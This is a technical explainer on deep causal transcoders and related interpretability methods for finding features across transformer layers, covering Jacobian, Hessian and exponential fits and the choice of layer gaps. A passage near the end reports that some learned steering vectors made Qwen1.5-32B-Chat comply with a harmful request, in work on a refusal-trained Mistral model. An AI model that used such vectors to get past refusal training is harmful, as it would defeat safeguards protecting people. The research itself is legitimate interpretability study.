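Fortunately, the true response map is available as a program, so one can differentiate it. Let $T^{(k)}$ be the collection of all $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\theta = 0$. $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, and $T^{(2)}$ is the Hessian tensor, a three-dimensional array that describes how the slopes change. Let $\hat T^{(k)}$ be the same thing for the DCT. Mack's loss is

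$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, \big\lVert R^k\, T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The factor $R^k$ appears because stretching the input by $R$ multiplies the $k$-th derivatives by $R^k$.

The scale controls which derivatives matter. If all the tensors $T^{(k)}$ were the same size, the $k$-th would enter the loss with weight $R^{2k}/k!$. For $R = 0.5$ the first three weights are 0.25, 0.03 and 0.003, so the Jacobian dominates. For $R = 2$ they are 4, 8 and about 10.7. (How to pick $R$ in practice is a problem of its own.)

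### Linear units and the Jacobian

A linear unit has no second or higher derivatives, so its parameters affect only the first term of the loss. The scale can go into the strengths, and fitting the DCT means writing the Jacobian $J = T^{(1)}$ as

$$J \approx \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell v_\ell^{\top}.$$

This alone does not determine the directions, because a matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. Requiring the $u_\ell$ to be orthogonal to one another, and the $v_\ell$ too, picks out the singular value decomposition (SVD), $J = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Since $J v_\ell = \sigma_\ell u_\ell$, the input directions are the right singular vectors (the columns of $V$) and the output directions are the left ones. Mack's step-by-step algorithm swaps the two, which must be a slip, because a variant of the same algorithm that needs less computation takes its input directions from the right singular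 vectors. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), for example, decomposes a Jacobian from a prompt to the model's prediction and finds that the right singular vectors decode to input tokens and the left ones to output tokens.

In the two-feature example with $k = 1$, the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its SVD pairs the input direction $(0.894, 0.447)$ with the output direction $(0.707, 0.707)$ at strength 1.26, and the input direction $(0.447, -0.894)$ with the output direction $(0.707, -0.707)$ at strength 0.63. The input directions are the normalized sum and difference of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Neither is a true feature, but the two units together reproduce the response perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a linear DCT has found the right directions.

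If the true directions are orthogonal and the strengths are all different, the SVD recovers them. When the singular values are well separated, a remainder $\varepsilon$ whose Jacobian is small in every direction moves the singular vectors only a little, even if the remainder is highly structured. But orthogonality is a strong assumption. It limits a DCT to at most as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and under the superposition hypothesis, models use many more.

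Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per dimension of the target layer, which is 4,096 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Mack's cheaper variant multiplies the response by a random matrix with 32 rows and differentiates the result, which takes 32 backward passes. The right singular vectors of this smaller Jacobian become the input directions, and multiplying each by the full $J$ gives its output direction. (Forward-mode differentiation does that without building $J$.)

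Mack found that this approximation often gave more useful features than the exact Jacobian, and took that as further evidence against orthogonality. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the variant's input directions are right singular vectors, which are always orthogonal. Only the output directions can overlap, and some other effect of the random projection might explain the improvement.

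### Other uses of averaged Jacobians

The linear case has had a second life in 2026. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute for each layer $\ell$ of several Claude models

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\tau'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\tau}} \right],$$

averaged over source tokens $\tau$, the same and later tokens $\tau' \ge \tau$, and a thousand prompts. This is again the average slope of a slice, with the final layer as its target. The perturbation is at one token at a time, where a DCT adds its vector at all of them.

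Gurnee and colleagues take their output directions from the rows of the model's last matrix, $W_U$, instead of from an SVD. Each row $w$ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The matching input direction, $J_\ell^{\top} w$, is the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises that token's score fastest on average, ignoring the final rescaling. Fixing the output directions in advance removes the ambiguity that otherwise required assuming orthogonality, but limits the search to concepts that one token can name. They call the set of sparse, non-negative combinations of these input directions the J-space, usually allowing at most 25 directions in a combination. The J-space typically accounts for only a small part of an activation's variance, and never more than 10%.

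The J-space component is small, but it seems to affect the model's answers. Replacing only this component of a concept's vector, such as the vector for a sport the model was representing, with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the vector instead, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Averaged first derivatives can evidently identify directions that the model uses, at least for what it can put into words. These results don't show whether an SVD of the same matrix would find those directions.

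*Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes an SVD of this averaged Jacobian. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the singular values fall off quickly, so a few input directions, which the paper calls "live", account for most of the average downstream effect. The remaining "quiet" directions may still carry meaning. A direction could even be quiet because it has strong effects that differ between prompts and cancel in the average.

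Averaging causes a more general problem. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose that on half of all prompts a slice passes on only the first coordinate, and on the other half only the second. The average is

$$\tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

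which halves every vector and has no preferred directions. Any pair of perpendicular vectors is a valid SVD of it. DCTs face the same problem, since they average the response before differentiating it.

The same paper notes that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. Poduval and colleagues' affine map and the linear response can therefore differ. If the activations were Gaussian, the two would estimate the same object, because Stein's lemma would make the average Jacobian with respect to a token's own source vector equal to the matrix fitted by least-squares regression.

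*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) raises another objection, that singular values don't show rotation. In the three models it studies, about 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's mean Jacobian come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. The objection is fair for work that looks only at singular values, but a linear DCT also keeps both sets of directions, and the angle between $v_\ell$ and $u_\ell$ shows how far the slice has turned a vector. The 98% figure is also not striking by itself, because a random Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, which leaves nearly 99% in complex pairs.

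### Quadratic units and the Hessian

Second derivatives can separate features that the Jacobian mixes. For quadratic units, the loss reduces to fitting the Hessian tensor:

$$T^{(2)} \approx \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \otimes v_\ell \otimes v_\ell,$$

which means that the entry in position $(i, j, k)$ is $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_{\ell,i}\, v_{\ell,j}\, v_{\ell,k}$. (The factor of 2 from differentiating $x^2$ goes into $\alpha_\ell$.) For each coordinate $i$ of the target layer, the tensor has one slice, in the sense of a square matrix of second derivatives.

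In the example with $k = 2$, those two matrices are, apart from the same factor of 2,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = v_1 v_1^{\top} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = v_2 v_2^{\top}.$$

Each has rank one, so each is the product of a single direction with itself. We can therefore recover the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ exactly, except for their signs, which we can't determine because $x^2$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$.

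This also works when the output directions are not the axes. Each coordinate's matrix is then generally a mixture of the form $a\, v_1 v_1^{\top} + b\, v_2 v_2^{\top}$. The determinant of any such mixture is $0.64\,ab$, so it has rank one only when $a$ or $b$ is zero. We can therefore find the features by searching for combinations of the coordinates' matrices that have rank one. Up to scale, there are only two, one for each feature. The same search is not possible with the Jacobian, because it is a single matrix with no others to combine it with.

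Second derivatives also help with the averaging problem. If each of two features responds quadratically and is active on only half the prompts, the average Hessian is still a sum of the same two rank-one matrices, each scaled by one half.

A quadratic DCT can still be misleading if the slice does something other than the hypothesis allows. Suppose an output depends on two features together, as the product $(v_1 \cdot \theta)(v_2 \cdot \theta)$. Since

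$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2,$$

two quadratic units reproduce this exactly, with input directions along the sum and the difference of $v_1$ and $v_2$ and opposite output directions. The fit has no error, but the units again stand for mixtures, and the fact that the slice combined two features is lost.

Finding the decomposition is much harder than computing an SVD. Finding the best fit to a general tensor is NP-hard, and ordinary gradient descent does badly even on clean synthetic data. The standard practical method is alternating least squares, which solves for one set of directions at a time while holding the others fixed. When Mack tried it, the units often collapsed onto a few uninteresting directions, perhaps because a few features were much stronger than the rest.

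Sharan and Valiant proposed a remedy in 2017, orthogonalized alternating least squares, which makes the current estimates orthogonal before each update. Mack's version repeats these steps:

1. Replace the input directions by an orthonormal set, using a QR decomposition. This keeps the first direction, removes from the second its component along the first, and so on.
2. Update every unit at once, with $u_\ell \leftarrow T^{(2)}(\cdot, v_\ell, v_\ell)$ and $v_\ell \leftarrow T^{(2)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \cdot)$.
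3. Scale all the directions back to length 1.

$T^{(2)}(\cdot, v, v)$ is the vector obtained by multiplying the tensor by $v$ along its last two axes and summing. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the full tensor would have about 69 billion entries, but automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing it. At the end, solving another least-squares problem gives the strengths.

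This procedure can miss the right answer even when that answer is unique, as the two-feature example shows. Orthogonalization never alters the first unit, so repeated updates push it towards the largest quadratic response, which is at the blend. The second unit then has to start at right angles to the blend, and its update leaves it there. The procedure returns $(0.894, 0.447)$ and $(0.447, -0.894)$, the same input directions as the SVD. This fit misses 32% of the Hessian's squared size, although an exact fit exists. The failure does not contradict Sharan and Valiant's theorem, because an overlap of 0.6 between two features in two dimensions is far outside the theorem's conditions.

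### Exponential units

The hidden layer uses exponential units because every derivative of $e^x - 1$ at zero equals 1, even though hardly anything in a transformer's MLPs grows exponentially. Each unit therefore contributes a term to the tensor of each order, and a computer can evaluate the infinite sum in the loss.

To see this, expand the squared error at order $k$:

$$\lVert R^k T^{(k)} \rVert^2 \;-\; 2 \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, R^k\, T^{(k)}(u_\ell, v_\ell, \dots, v_\ell) \;+\; \sum_{\ell, \ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'} (u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'}) (v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'})^k.$$

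The first term does not depend on the DCT. Now divide by $k!$ and add up all the orders. The middle terms become the Taylor series of the response to $R v_\ell$, and the last ones become the series for $e^x - 1$. Minimizing the loss is then the same as maximizing

$$\underbrace{\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \cdot \Delta(R v_\ell)}_{\text{causal importance}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac12 \sum_{\ell, \ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'} (u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'}) \big( e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1 \big)}_{\text{similarity penalty}}.$$

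The causal importance is large when adding $R v_\ell$ at the source moves the target far along $u_\ell$. The penalty discourages duplicates by growing when two units have both similar input directions and similar output directions. With a single unit, the best $u$ points along the response, and the causal term is $\alpha$ times the response's length. Mack and Turner's earlier search was therefore roughly equivalent to maximizing the causal term alone, with the right-angle constraint in place of the penalty.

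The theorem requires $R$ to be no larger than the radius of convergence of the Taylor series of $\Delta$, because the series does not add up to the response beyond that radius. The radius is probably finite for real models, because their smooth activation functions, attention weights and rescaling steps have singularities at some complex-valued inputs, which limit where the series converges even on real inputs. It is unclear how large the radius is for a ten-layer slice.

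If the radius of convergence is finite, the derivatives grow about as fast as $k!$, and the sum of $\lVert R^k T^{(k)} \rVert^2 / k!$ is infinite for every positive $R$. The loss is therefore infinite for every DCT. The two remaining sums are finite inside the radius, so the objective in terms of causal importance is still well defined, and it is probably better to treat that objective as the definition.

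One can also evaluate the objective outside the radius of convergence, or where the series converges to the wrong function. In the French example, every derivative of $\max(0, a - 1)$ at $a = 0$ is zero, so a loss that used only derivatives at that point could never detect "reply in French". The causal term with $R = 2$ uses the actual response, $(3, 1)$, which includes that effect. The theorem no longer applies here, but what replaces it may well be more useful.

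Exponential units are limited by their fixed shape. Their second derivative always equals their first, whereas a real circuit might respond almost linearly, or not at all until some threshold. At a given $R$, a single strength $\alpha_\ell$ cannot match all such curves. The directions $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ may still be correct when the curve is wrong, because a circuit of the assumed form has the same directions in its tensors of every order.

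### Orthogonalized gradient iteration

Mack trains exponential DCTs with a procedure called orthogonalized gradient iteration, which carries the steps for quadratic units over to the new objective. It starts from estimates such as those of the 32-row linear variant, and each round has three steps:

1. Make the input directions orthonormal with a QR decomposition.
2. For each unit, run the model with $R v_\ell$ added at the source layer. The resulting change at the target, $\Delta(R v_\ell)$, is the gradient of $u_\ell \cdot \Delta(R v_\ell)$ with respect to $u_\ell$. One backward pass gives the gradient with respect to $v_\ell$, which is $R\, J(R v_\ell)^{\top} u_\ell$, where $J(R v_\ell)$ is the Jacobian of the response at the perturbed point.
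3. Replace $u_\ell$ and $v_\ell$ by these gradients and scale both to length 1.

After the last round, the strengths come from solving the linear equations

$$K\alpha = c, \qquad K_{\ell\ell'} = (u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})\big(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1\big), \qquad c_\ell = u_\ell \cdot \Delta(R v_\ell).$$

Each update replaces the current vector with the gradient, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would add a small multiple of the gradient to it. This is like taking an infinitely long step. At the best point on a sphere, the gradient is parallel to the vector, because otherwise moving along the sphere would increase the objective, so the replacement leaves the best point unchanged. If the slice were exactly linear, the updates would be $u \leftarrow Jv$ and $v \leftarrow J^{\top}u$, a classical way of computing singular vectors.

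The updates don't use the similarity penalty. Orthogonalization keeps the units apart instead, and because it happens at the start of a round, the final directions can still overlap. If the first unit has found $(1, 0)$ in the quadratic example, orthogonalization moves the second unit to $(0, 1)$, whose dot product is 0 with $v_1$ and 0.8 with $v_2$. Only the second feature contributes to the gradient, so the update moves the unit to exactly $(0.6, 0.8)$. The earlier search could not have made this correction because it kept its vectors orthogonal throughout.

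The first unit in that example aligned with the blend, but whether this happens depends on the scale $R$. Let the response along each axis be $e^{cx} - 1$, where $x$ is the dot product with that feature's direction and $c$ grows in proportion to $R$. With $c = 1$, the squared length of the response is 4.18 at the blend and 3.63 at a true direction, so the first unit still aligns with the blend. With $c = 5$, it is about 15,000 at the blend and 22,100 at a true direction. A larger push gives more weight to the higher derivatives, which favour the separate features, although those derivatives are likely to be noisier in a real network.

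Mack does not orthogonalize the output directions. In early experiments, orthogonalizing them as well made training less stable and the features less interesting, possibly because many source directions feed into a smaller number of target directions, in which case forcing the outputs to be orthogonal would be a mistake.

With enough units, the procedure usually converges in about ten rounds, while the earlier search needed 100 to 1,000 steps. With 512 units, ten rounds take $10 \times 512 = 5{,}120$ backward passes. The full Jacobian of the same 7-billion-parameter model takes 4,096, so an exponential DCT needs about 25% more backward passes, plus a QR decomposition in each round that takes little compute. Mack reports that training on one prompt takes around 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor.

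### Which directions can be recovered

Suppose that the hypothesis is exactly true and $\varepsilon$ is zero. Whether the data determine the directions, and whether a known algorithm is sure to find them, are different matters:

| Units | Conditions that make the directions unique | Guarantee for the algorithm Mack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Input and output directions both orthogonal, all strengths different | The SVD finds them exactly |
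| Quadratic | Input directions linearly independent, no two output directions parallel | None for the simplified version |
| Exponential | The same conditions suffice, and parallel output directions are also allowed | None |

The conditions for the quadratic and exponential cases are sufficient but not necessary. For random directions, an algorithm by Ding and colleagues recovers on the order of $d^{1.5}$ of them from a Hessian of dimension $d$. Ignoring constants, that is about 260,000 features for $d = 4{,}096$, far more than the number of dimensions in the stream. But the running time grows as $d^{6.05}$, or roughly $7 \times 10^{21}$ steps at this size, and Mack did not try the algorithm.

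Sharan and Valiant's guarantee holds only when the number of features is much smaller than $d$. Their proof also doesn't carry over to Mack's version of the algorithm, which saves computation by merging two separate estimates of the input directions into one. As they stand, neither of Mack's procedures can learn more features than the stream has dimensions, even where more are identifiable, because a QR decomposition can't produce more than $d$ orthonormal vectors. Mack thinks this is acceptable when the training set is a handful of prompts, since only a few features are likely to matter there.

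The condition about parallel output directions could matter more in practice if, as suspected, many source directions lead to few target directions. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ both write to the same $u$, the Hessian contains only the sum $v_1 v_1^{\top} + v_2 v_2^{\top}$. The directions $(v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ give the same matrix, so the ambiguity of the linear case returns. Third derivatives resolve it, because $v_1 \otimes v_1 \otimes v_1 + v_2 \otimes v_2 \otimes v_2$ has no other decomposition into two such terms.

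This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to prefer exponential units, which use derivatives of every order. Exponential units also produced the steering vectors that generalized best in Mack's experiments. But nobody has proved that orthogonalized gradient iteration recovers the true directions under any conditions, and Mack describes a demonstration on synthetic data with known directions as very preliminary.

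## Choosing which layers to compare

Training a DCT requires first choosing a source layer and a target layer. The response map, the change between these layers that the DCT decomposes, may look quite different for a slice of two layers than for a slice of twenty. ReSAEs require a similar choice, but the change they decompose is the affine residual.

### The argument for a large gap

Mack's DCTs span about ten layers. The argument for such a large gap has three premises:

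1. If we add an unimportant direction at the source, its effect fades over the following layers.
2. The effect of an important direction persists.
3. A wide slice contains more of the circuits behind high-level behaviour.

If all three are true, a distant target filters out the directions that hardly matter and keeps a wide range of those that do.

For the claim about fading, Mack cites work from 2018 by Arora and colleagues on how deep networks dampen noise. But fading is not automatic in a transformer, because the residual stream carries every added vector forward. Suppose a small perturbation $\delta$ reaches a sublayer whose output has the slopes $J_F$. The perturbation becomes $\delta + J_F\delta$, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) expands its squared length as

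$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lVert J_F \delta \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top} J_F\, \delta.$$

The perturbation shrinks only if the last term is negative and outweighs the middle one, so the sublayer has to add a vector that points partly against the perturbation. If each sublayer instead added a vector at right angles to the perturbation and 0.3 times as long, the perturbation would more than double over ten layers. *Chaos in reason* argues that residual connections allow perturbations to persist and eventually grow.

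Some measurements do show perturbations fading in later layers. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added vectors for concepts such as "dust" and "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the later layers with an unmodified run. The cosine similarity between the two runs returned towards 1. This could partly be because the stream's norm grows with depth, so a constant perturbation changes its direction less. But the component of the change along the added vector also decayed exponentially, which means that later updates were cancelling it.

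These vectors represented meaningful concepts, so important directions can fade too. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise reports that later layers partly undo perturbations to the few dimensions most closely tied to the model's prediction.

The effects of an added vector can still grow while the vector itself fades. In one of Hahami and colleagues' tests, the model had to pick which of ten sentences had received the vector, and it was right in up to 88% of cases when they added the vector at layer 2. In a five-sentence version, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, they also read an answer from the stream at intermediate layers. That answer was correct in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. A DCT can represent such an effect because its output directions don't have to resemble its input directions.

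The argument only needs important effects to shrink more slowly or grow faster than unimportant ones. The unimportant effects don't have to vanish. Suppose two effects start at the same size, and the unimportant one shrinks by 5% per layer while the important one grows by 5%. The important effect is then 1.1 times as large as the other after one layer and 2.7 times as large after ten. There is some evidence that directions differ a lot in their effects. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification*, randomizing about four prediction-related dimensions at an early layer changed the next-token probabilities as much as halving thousands of others. But that experiment measured the effect on the output, not how it developed from layer to layer.

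Evidence is mixed on whether important effects persist. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layer's own contribution changed. Layers that built directly on each other were not always close together, so some of what a layer writes remains usable many layers later.

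Persistence doesn't have to mean importance, though. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared SAE features at layers 0 and 1 of a model. Features for one specific token kept their direction much better than polysemantic ones. Their similarity across the two layers was 10.7 standard deviations above chance, against 4.0 for the polysemantic features. What lasts may often be something as plain as which word the model is looking at. (This is only one step between layers, and it concerns directions, while Mack's premise concerns effects.)

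The premise about circuits is nearly true by construction. In Mack's shallow circuits, a later layer uses the output of an earlier one. The added vector can stand in for that output, so only the later layer has to be inside the slice. Doubling the gap doubles the number of layers that can fill this role. But several short slices would cover the same layers, so this is a reason to cover many layers, though not necessarily with a single DCT.

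The position of the slice also matters. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of the model, the contributions of later layers changed much less than after skipping an early one. Skipping such a layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Late layers still mattered for predicting the current token, but they seem to work on it largely independently of one another. A wide slice in the second half might therefore contain few multi-step circuits.

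### The argument against a large gap

Mack also gives reasons not to make the slice too long. The network may erase or reuse directions along the way, the slice may do things that a shallow model cannot describe, and longer slices take more compute.

There is decent evidence that later layers erase some of what earlier layers wrote. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study of a small transformer in which several attention heads removed what a head in the first layer had written. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. The values started near zero, were mostly positive for a while, and were then largely negative until the middle of the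 network, where they switched sharply to positive.

A single cosine is a crude measure of this. Csordás and colleagues point out that superposition makes it harder to interpret, and that if a layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine would show only the erasure. The measurements also come from only ten maths problems.

Erasure is a problem for a DCT only if it removes a circuit's output as well as its input. Suppose the source is layer 10 and the target is layer 20. Layer 14 reads the added feature and writes a second one, and layer 18 erases the first. The DCT still captures the second feature. If layer 18 also erased the second feature after using it to compute something else, the DCT would capture only the result of that computation, and its output direction would be hard to label.

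The worry about fit needs a more careful statement, because a long chain of steps is not a problem in itself. If each step depends only on the one before, the whole chain is still a single curve from one input direction to one output direction, which is the form that Mack's hypothesis assumes. The trouble starts when later steps combine the results of earlier ones. Take a slice that computes

$$\max\big(0,\; \max(0, a-1) + \max(0, b-1) - 1\big).$$

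The output depends only on $a$ near $(a, b) = (4, 0)$ and only on $b$ near $(0, 4)$. However, a push of 2 along both axes gives 1, while the same push along either axis alone gives 0. No single DCT unit can represent this behavior. Several units could approximate it, but their input directions would be parts of an approximation rather than features.

A longer slice allows more such combinations, but it is unclear how often models use them. Csordás and colleagues expected models to use more layers on questions with more reasoning steps, and found no sign that they did. This is mildly reassuring for anyone fitting a shallow model, but a direct measurement is missing, since Mack does not report how the error of a DCT grows with the gap between layers.

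Training time is currently the weakest objection to a large gap between the compared layers. It is roughly proportional to the gap, so training a DCT over twenty layers would still take only about a minute on one prompt. Training time matters more for very deep models, because the layers have to run one after another and extra hardware can't speed that up much.

### The layers used for DCTs

Mack's standard setting uses layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target, which are about a third and just under two thirds of the way through the 32-layer Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. On a version of Mistral-7B retrained to resist harmful requests, Mack kept the ten-layer gap but tried several source layers, and layer 5 looked the most promising. So the best source layer seems to vary between models, or at least between uses.

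To see whether deeper models need a longer slice, Mack trained a DCT on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers, using a single harmful request as training data. Mack again used layers 10 and 20 and left the other settings unchanged. The vectors had effects similar to those in the smaller model. Some made the 32B model comply with the request, and others turned the conversation into games or role-play. Mack concludes that a constant gap between the layers may be enough, but cautions that this is based on a couple of hours of experiments and some earlier tinkering. The conclusion also relies on reading the outputs rather than scoring them.

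The two slices may not be comparable. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper Qwen model and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. If that also holds for Mack's two models, layers 10 to 20 of the 64-layer model correspond to layers 5 to 10 of the 32-layer one. In that case, Mack's experiment changed both the position and the effective length of the slice, and the method still found vectors that worked. This is some evidence that the method isn't very sensitive to the choice of layers, but it doesn't support a gap of ten layers over five or fifteen, because Mack does not compare DCTs with different gaps.

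One could easily run such a comparison by keeping the source at layer 10, training DCTs with targets at layers 12, 15, 20 and 25, and testing how well each predicts the response to vectors it was not trained on. Mack suggests that for a complete inventory of features, one may eventually want either a larger gap between source and target or a fixed gap at many source layers.

### The ReSAE sweep on Gemma 2 9B

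For the affine residual, there is at least a sweep. Poduval and colleagues trained ReSAEs on Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, with three spacings between layers 2 and 26:

| Gap | Layers replaced | Number of layers | Latents behind the layer-26 reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 | 7 | 1,120 |
| 6 | 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 | 5 | 800 |
| 8 | 2, 10, 18, 26 | 4 | 640 |

The last column is the average number of active latents per token, 160 for each layer in the chain. The affine map explained less of the later layer's variance as the gap between layers grew. Under sequential replacement, cross-entropy rose by 0.743 to 1.093 with ReSAEs and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary SAEs, depending on the gap. ReSAEs reduced the geometric mean probability of the correct token to between a third and a half of its original value, and ordinary SAEs reduced it to between a tenth and a fifth.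 ReSAEs therefore do much less damage than ordinary SAEs but still badly impair the model.

This does not show which gap is best, as Poduval and colleagues say. Other things change along with the gap. A smaller gap means more replacements, each of which can add errors, but also more latents behind the final reconstruction. A cleaner test would replace just two layers, keeping the later one at layer 26 and varying the earlier one between 22, 20 and 18.

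Under teacher forcing, the ReSAEs' rise was only 0.026 to 0.058 across the three spacings. Only the last replacement affects the output in that mode, so this compares three reconstructions of layer 26, all of which are good.

Besides cross-entropy, the gap also affects how easily we can tell where a feature came from. At a very small gap, the residual contains little beyond what one or two layers computed, so a latent is good evidence of its feature's origin. As the gap grows and the map explains less, the residual approaches the full activation minus its average, and a ReSAE becomes more like an ordinary SAE. The best gap for tracing a feature's origin could therefore be much smaller than the best gap for replacing activations.

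### How long a latent stays active

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues used their single dictionary for all layers to test how long features keep the same direction. They found that a latent was usually active at only one layer for a given token, rather than switching on at some layer and remaining active afterwards, as they had expected. Across the data, though, most latents were active at many different layers.

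They measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across layers using the variance of the layer number, weighted by how active the latent is at each layer. If a latent is active only at layer 5 on one token and only at layer 15 on another, with equal strength, the variance is 0 for each token but 25 for the two together. In the real models, the variance for a single latent over ten million tokens was between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all latents. The variance for one latent on one token was about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all the tokens.

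Suppose activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, so that the total variance is about 48. With middling values of 70% and 5%, the variance on one token is about 1.7, which is a standard deviation of 1.3 layers. By this measure, a feature lasts for a few layers at most, and two layers ten apart would share few active latents on any one token.

The information itself is probably not so short-lived. A latent stops being active if its feature's direction rotates, even when the feature is otherwise intact. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which applies a learned affine map to each layer to bring it closer to the final one. Surprisingly, this didn't clearly make latents active at more layers. But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which may not align individual features between middle layers. The SAE also keeps only the 32 largest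 latents at each layer, after rescaling the activations to a standard size, so a feature of constant strength would eventually fall below the cut-off as the residual stream grows.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that in transformers trained on gene-expression data, only 2–3% of SAE features at any layer matched one at the next layer. It is unclear whether this result applies to language models, and the low matching rate is partly an artifact of training the SAEs separately.

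The multi-layer SAE results mainly strengthen the case against taking plain differences between distant layers, because nearly every feature could look deleted and replaced after ten layers. They are less of a problem for ReSAEs, whose affine map can follow a rotation, or for DCTs, which learn separate directions at the source and the target. Larger models may behave differently, since neighbouring layers became more similar and latents were active at more layers as model size increased. However, the models in the study had at most about three billion parameters.

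### Which features pass through linearly

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) tested which features an affine map can carry from one layer to another. They fitted ridge regressions between layers of Gemma 2 2B, much like those of Poduval and colleagues, but scored the predictions one feature at a time. On tokens where a feature with SAE decoder direction $d_f$ was active, they compared $d_f \cdot h_t$ with $d_f \cdot \hat h_t$, where $h_t$ is the later layer's activation and $\hat h_t$ is its prediction from the earlier layer. A high $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) means that the feature passed through linearly. A low $R^2$ suggests that the layers in between computed the feature, or that it came from another token.

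These scores indicate which features a ReSAE would discard. If a feature has an $R^2$ of 0.95, the residual retains only 5% of its variance. With layer 10 as the target, many features scored above 0.95 at gaps of 1 and 4. Fewer did at longer gaps, or at later target layers even when the gap was short. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the stream has spare room in early layers, and that later layers delete old information to make space for new features.

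They also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in linear transport:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}.$$

Here the $\rho_i$ are the canonical correlations, which measure how well the earlier layer predicts each of a set of uncorrelated directions at the later one. The formula measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are, so the result would be the full 2,304 dimensions even if every correlation were 0.5. The estimate fell from 2,198 dimensions at a gap of 1 to 1,453 at a gap of 7 and 1,291 at a gap of 10. This decline shows that linear prediction becomes concentrated in fewer directions, but the other thousand dimensions may still carry information forward.

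Even over ten layers, an affine map preserves a lot of what the model needs. When the researchers replaced the stream at five of 256 tokens with the map's prediction, the damage to the model's predictions at a gap of 10 was 7.1% of the damage from setting those vectors to zero. At gaps below 5 it was under 1.2%. (Zeroing the stream is about the worst thing one can do to it, so these percentages are flattering.)

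Oddly, the average $R^2$ for features at layer 21 was lowest at a gap of 10 and then improved as the source moved further back. Szablewski and Masiak don't explain this. It may have to do with how they selected features, since they favoured those active on only a few different tokens. The current token is probably easiest to identify in the earliest layers, before context has been mixed in, so a map from layer 1 could predict such features better than a map from layer 11.

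The study covers one model and maps each token only to itself. It also can't distinguish a feature that passed through the slice from one the slice computed as a linear combination of earlier features, so it underestimates how much is new.

For ReSAEs, the results are evidence against even spacing. A gap of 4 layers removes many old features early in the model and fewer later, so what counts as a "new" feature depends on depth. One could instead choose the layers so that each map explains about the same share of variance, which would probably mean wide gaps early and narrow ones later.

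Some loss of linearity is useful for DCTs, because it gives quadratic and exponential units more nonlinear structure to fit. But the transport scores are only a rough guide to how linear a DCT's slice will be, because they are computed from ordinary activations rather than added vectors.

### One sublayer at a time

Researchers using transcoders seldom have to choose how far apart the compared layers should be, because each transcoder decomposes the update function of a single MLP, which fixes both the source and the target. They can train a transcoder for every MLP and decide later which layers to look at. Cross-layer transcoders fix only the layer they read from, and training determines how far past it each latent writes.

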